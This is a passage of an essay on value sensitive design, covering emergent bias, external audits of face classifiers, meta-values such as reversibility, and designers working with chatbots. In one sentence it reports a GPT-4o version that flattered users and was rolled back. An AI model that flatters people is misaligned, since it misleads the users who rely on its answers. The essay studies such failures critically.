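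However, the experiment needs a standard of success, and a designer who treats every value as provisional may not have one. The woman's annoyance is evidence that something went wrong, but people can also get used to a loss of privacy. A later account based on Dewey, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, helps by treating values as hypotheses that people carry over from earlier experience and use to judge new situations. A designer can therefore rely on what people have learned about privacy elsewhere while testing whether it fits this home.

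Value sensitive design already allows such revision. For example, Friedman's team added minimal distraction to its criteria for consent only after testing its redesigned browser. The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis, which matters when a schedule has time for a long conceptual study but not for a trial.

### Watching a system after release

To address emergent bias, Friedman and Nissenbaum suggested in 1996 that designers anticipate the likely settings of use, design for them, and state clearly where the system is not suitable. They also suggested that if the setting changes and a bias appears, the people in charge should correct it, as the organisers of the residency match did for couples.

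The second suggestion, adding a warning, takes little effort but is weak. A first screen reading "for immigration lawyers only" might have warned volunteers not to rely on the British Nationality Act program, but a volunteer with a queue of clients and no lawyer might have used it anyway. A warning also mostly reaches direct stakeholders, and the client who gets bad advice may never see the screen.

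The third suggestion depends on somebody noticing the bias. Van der Weij and colleagues want designers to monitor values throughout a product's life and to try risky products on a small scale first. The tool ValueMonitor traces which values appear in written sources about a technology. It could reveal a growing concern about wind turbine noise, but it would be slow to detect harms to people who rarely write or are not written about, such as the Pakistani women who could not read a cash machine's instructions. To detect those harms, a monitoring programme would need spot checks that measure something other than the target the system already pursues.

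Van der Weij and colleagues also suggest choosing designs that remain acceptable if people's priorities change. Suppose one turbine scores 10 for energy and 2 for quietness, and another scores 8 for both. If energy counts for 90 per cent and quietness for 10, the first turbine wins 9.2 to 8. If people later weigh the two equally, it loses 6 to 8. The second turbine has the higher average across both sets of priorities (8 against 7.6), so it is the more robust choice. But this method accounts only for changes in the weight of values that designers have thought of, so a team that had never considered noise would still have chosen the first turbine.

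Outside audits may find problems that a company has missed. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for classifying people as male or female from photographs. The worst program misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

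This is good evidence that a public audit can get companies to act, though nobody had measured the two other companies earlier, so they may have been improving too. The companies also knew which photographs the auditors had used, and a program can improve more on a known test than in actual use. Greater accuracy doesn't always benefit the people in the pictures either, since it makes the software more useful for watching them.

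Audits that companies arrange for themselves may achieve less. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. Employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so an employer without a published report may have broken the law or may have had nothing to audit.

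### Meta-values for systems that learn

An audit of a learning system may be out of date within months. Van de Poel therefore distinguishes between values for what a system does, such as fairness, and values for how it may change, which he calls meta-values. He suggests reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability as meta-values. For example, a system could save earlier versions of itself so that people could restore one if it began to cause harm. It would also need records of how it had changed, so that people could prevent the same harm from happening again.

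Van de Poel wants designers to build in the meta-values so that the system cannot unlearn them. He excludes fairness and the avoidance of harm from these values because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change over time.

Reversibility allowed OpenAI to start replacing the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one within days, without first having to understand the fault fully. But restoring a program does not undo its earlier effects. People who switched off X's algorithmic feed, for instance, probably went on following the activists it had shown them. Van de Poel accepts this limit and requires only that people can reverse changes in the system itself. Reversal also depends on somebody wanting it. Facebook could have changed its formula much sooner, but its managers did not want to lose engagement.

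Other researchers hope to give machines moral reasoning so that the machines can keep their own development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of, so engineers are far from being able to build it. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023 because chatbots can discuss moral problems in detail, although a chatbot that argues well about a moral problem may still act badly.

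His second objection would hold even if the machines reasoned well. Engineers who try to control more of a system's surroundings tend to make the system more complex and its parts more tightly connected, which makes it more vulnerable to unexpected events. A moral module would add another part that could interact with the rest in unplanned ways. The experiments on insecure code make this worry more plausible, because they show that training a model in one area can change its behaviour in many others. They do not show that moral training would do more harm than good, which would need testing for each system.

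Van de Poel prefers designs that leave room for people to intervene. Engineers often make products safer by limiting what users can do. For example, a chainsaw with a lock-out switch runs only when the user presses two controls at once, which keeps both hands away from the chain. He accepts the loss of freedom in that case, but thinks most systems should let people adapt them, partly because users may have different priorities from the designers. That freedom also allows misuse, so designers have to weigh this risk against the benefits in each case.

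### What employees can do about a concern

All these methods depend on someone being able to act on the findings. The information scientist Katie Shilton studied how people did this in a university laboratory that built phone applications for collecting data about people's daily lives. In a 2013 article, she called working practices "values levers" when they opened up discussion of values and helped a team agree on those values as design criteria. One lever was having team members test the product on themselves. An engineer who carries a tracking phone for a week and then sees a map of her own movements better understands why users might want to delete their data. *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction* (Shilton, 2018) lists levers among several approaches for bringing ethics into ordinary workplaces.

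Values levers fit into work that teams already do. But they may be less effective at a company than in a university laboratory, which has no shareholders and whose researchers have to satisfy an ethics board. An engineer at a company may have the same insight as a university researcher but lack the power to act on it.

*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) gives the example of a user experience designer at a large software company, whom Wong calls Francine. She told Wong in 2018 that she and her colleagues had learned that a client seeking help with its software was involved in harming migrant families at international borders. Francine and a co-worker drafted a letter of protest. Her immediate manager was supportive, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client. Most ethics tools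 encourage people to identify problems and speak up, as Francine did, but in this case doing so did not stop the client from getting help.

Wong concludes that researchers should spend less effort on new tools for individual designers and more on the conditions designers work under, including company procedures, professional communities and law. For instance, a company could redesign its existing privacy and security reviews so that employees could also raise other harms. One incident cannot show how often companies ignore such concerns, and this one was about whom to serve, a question no design tool would have settled. But Facebook's staff met the same obstacle when they proposed changes that would reduce engagement. Wong also cites a growing body of research on how business priorities limit what ethics staff can do.

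Supporters of value sensitive design have conceded much of this. In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) report that one group at the workshop concluded that projects had mostly not addressed power directly. Many had been based on the assumption that company policies and the law would support people who tried to do the right thing.

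### Designers who ask an AI for ideas

Many designers now develop their first ideas with a chatbot, which has its own tendencies. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) observed 18 professional designers to find out how this affects their thinking about values (*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*). Each chose one value from a list of ten, spent 20 minutes using AI tools to sketch a future AI product for designers, and then gave an interview.

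Most of the 18 designers chose efficiency, although the list also included privacy, autonomy and trust. Those who chose it tended to settle on an idea quickly, and many of their sketches looked alike. Designers who chose values such as creativity or sustainability had more trouble getting useful suggestions, rejected more of them and thought harder about what their value meant. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to make their value concrete. They were better at recognising possible harms than at describing what serving the value would look like. This suggests that starting from harms, as in the plaza example, may suit designers better than starting from ideals.

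Some participants accepted suggestions because they sounded technically competent and seemed to fit the chosen value. One realised only later that the AI's ideas had given them a false sense of having explored the possibilities. Pausing before accepting a suggestion helped several participants find problems.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues attribute the popularity of efficiency partly to the AI tools designers use every day. That is possible, but the participants chose their value before the exercise began, and efficiency is an obvious choice for a product meant to help people work. A comparison group sketching without AI would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers say their findings are not evidence of successful value sensitive design.

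Interviews about values also have a more general weakness, which is that the answers may not show how values affect design. *Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* (2024) analyses designers' answers to questions about how values influence their work. Many justified their values by explaining where those values came from, but had difficulty describing how they affected decisions. The analysis suggests that designers may give such answers partly to present themselves well. A designer who says that a method made her more aware of privacy may be right, but her products are better evidence of the method's effect.

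### Evidence about outcomes

Much of the evidence for these methods concerns what designers noticed, said or built. Friedman and Harbers's group describes the early evidence for value sensitive design as proof of concept. Many people had claimed that nobody could deliberately build values into technical work, so a finished design, such as the modified browser, counted as a success. The group lists the approach's impact among the open questions. Wong notes that researchers often test ethics tools for usability in laboratories or classrooms, which shows whether people can use a tool but not whether it improves any product.

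The office screen shows why outcomes need a separate test, even when a careful method has identified the right values and stakeholders. Kahn and colleagues reported in 2008 that people's heart rates recovered from mild stress no better beside the screen than beside a blank wall, while a real window did help. On this measure, the screen failed to deliver the benefit its designers wanted. Early results had suggested that people looked at it as often as at a real window, so anyone who counted only glances might have called it a success.

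There is better evidence that particular changes can alter what a system does:

| Change | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint checks for cash payments in Pakistan | Whether women collected their own money | The probability more than tripled |
| A new target for the hospital algorithm | Extra illness among black patients with the same scores as white patients | Fell by 84% |
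| Applicants making the offers in the residency match | Jobs assigned under each algorithm | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants affected |
| A public audit of face-classification software | Errors for darker-skinned women | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points |

Only the Pakistani result directly measures whether a value was realized in practice, but a woman who collects the money may not get to decide how to spend it. The hospital study measured scores, and better scores improve health only if hospitals act on them and the extra care works. The comparison of matching algorithms used real preference lists, but the audit used a fixed set of photographs. None of the four studies tested value sensitive design. They show that changing a rule or a target can reduce a known harm, which is easier than finding a harm nobody has noticed.

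Researchers could test a general method by randomly assigning design teams either to use it or to spend the same time on ordinary user research. They could then give the products to similar groups of people and, a year later, compare the harms and benefits to users and non-users. Random assignment matters because teams that choose an ethical method probably already care more about ethics. Such a trial would be expensive, and a few dozen teams might be too few to detect a moderate effect.

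Publishing failures would be an easier first step. Friedman and colleagues (2021) note that collections of design cases typically include only successes, and they call for collecting failed projects too. They also ask how to tell whether a failure came from the method, an unskilled designer or a badly framed project. Without such a collection, the published cases can show that value sensitive design sometimes finds a problem in time, but not how often it misses one.
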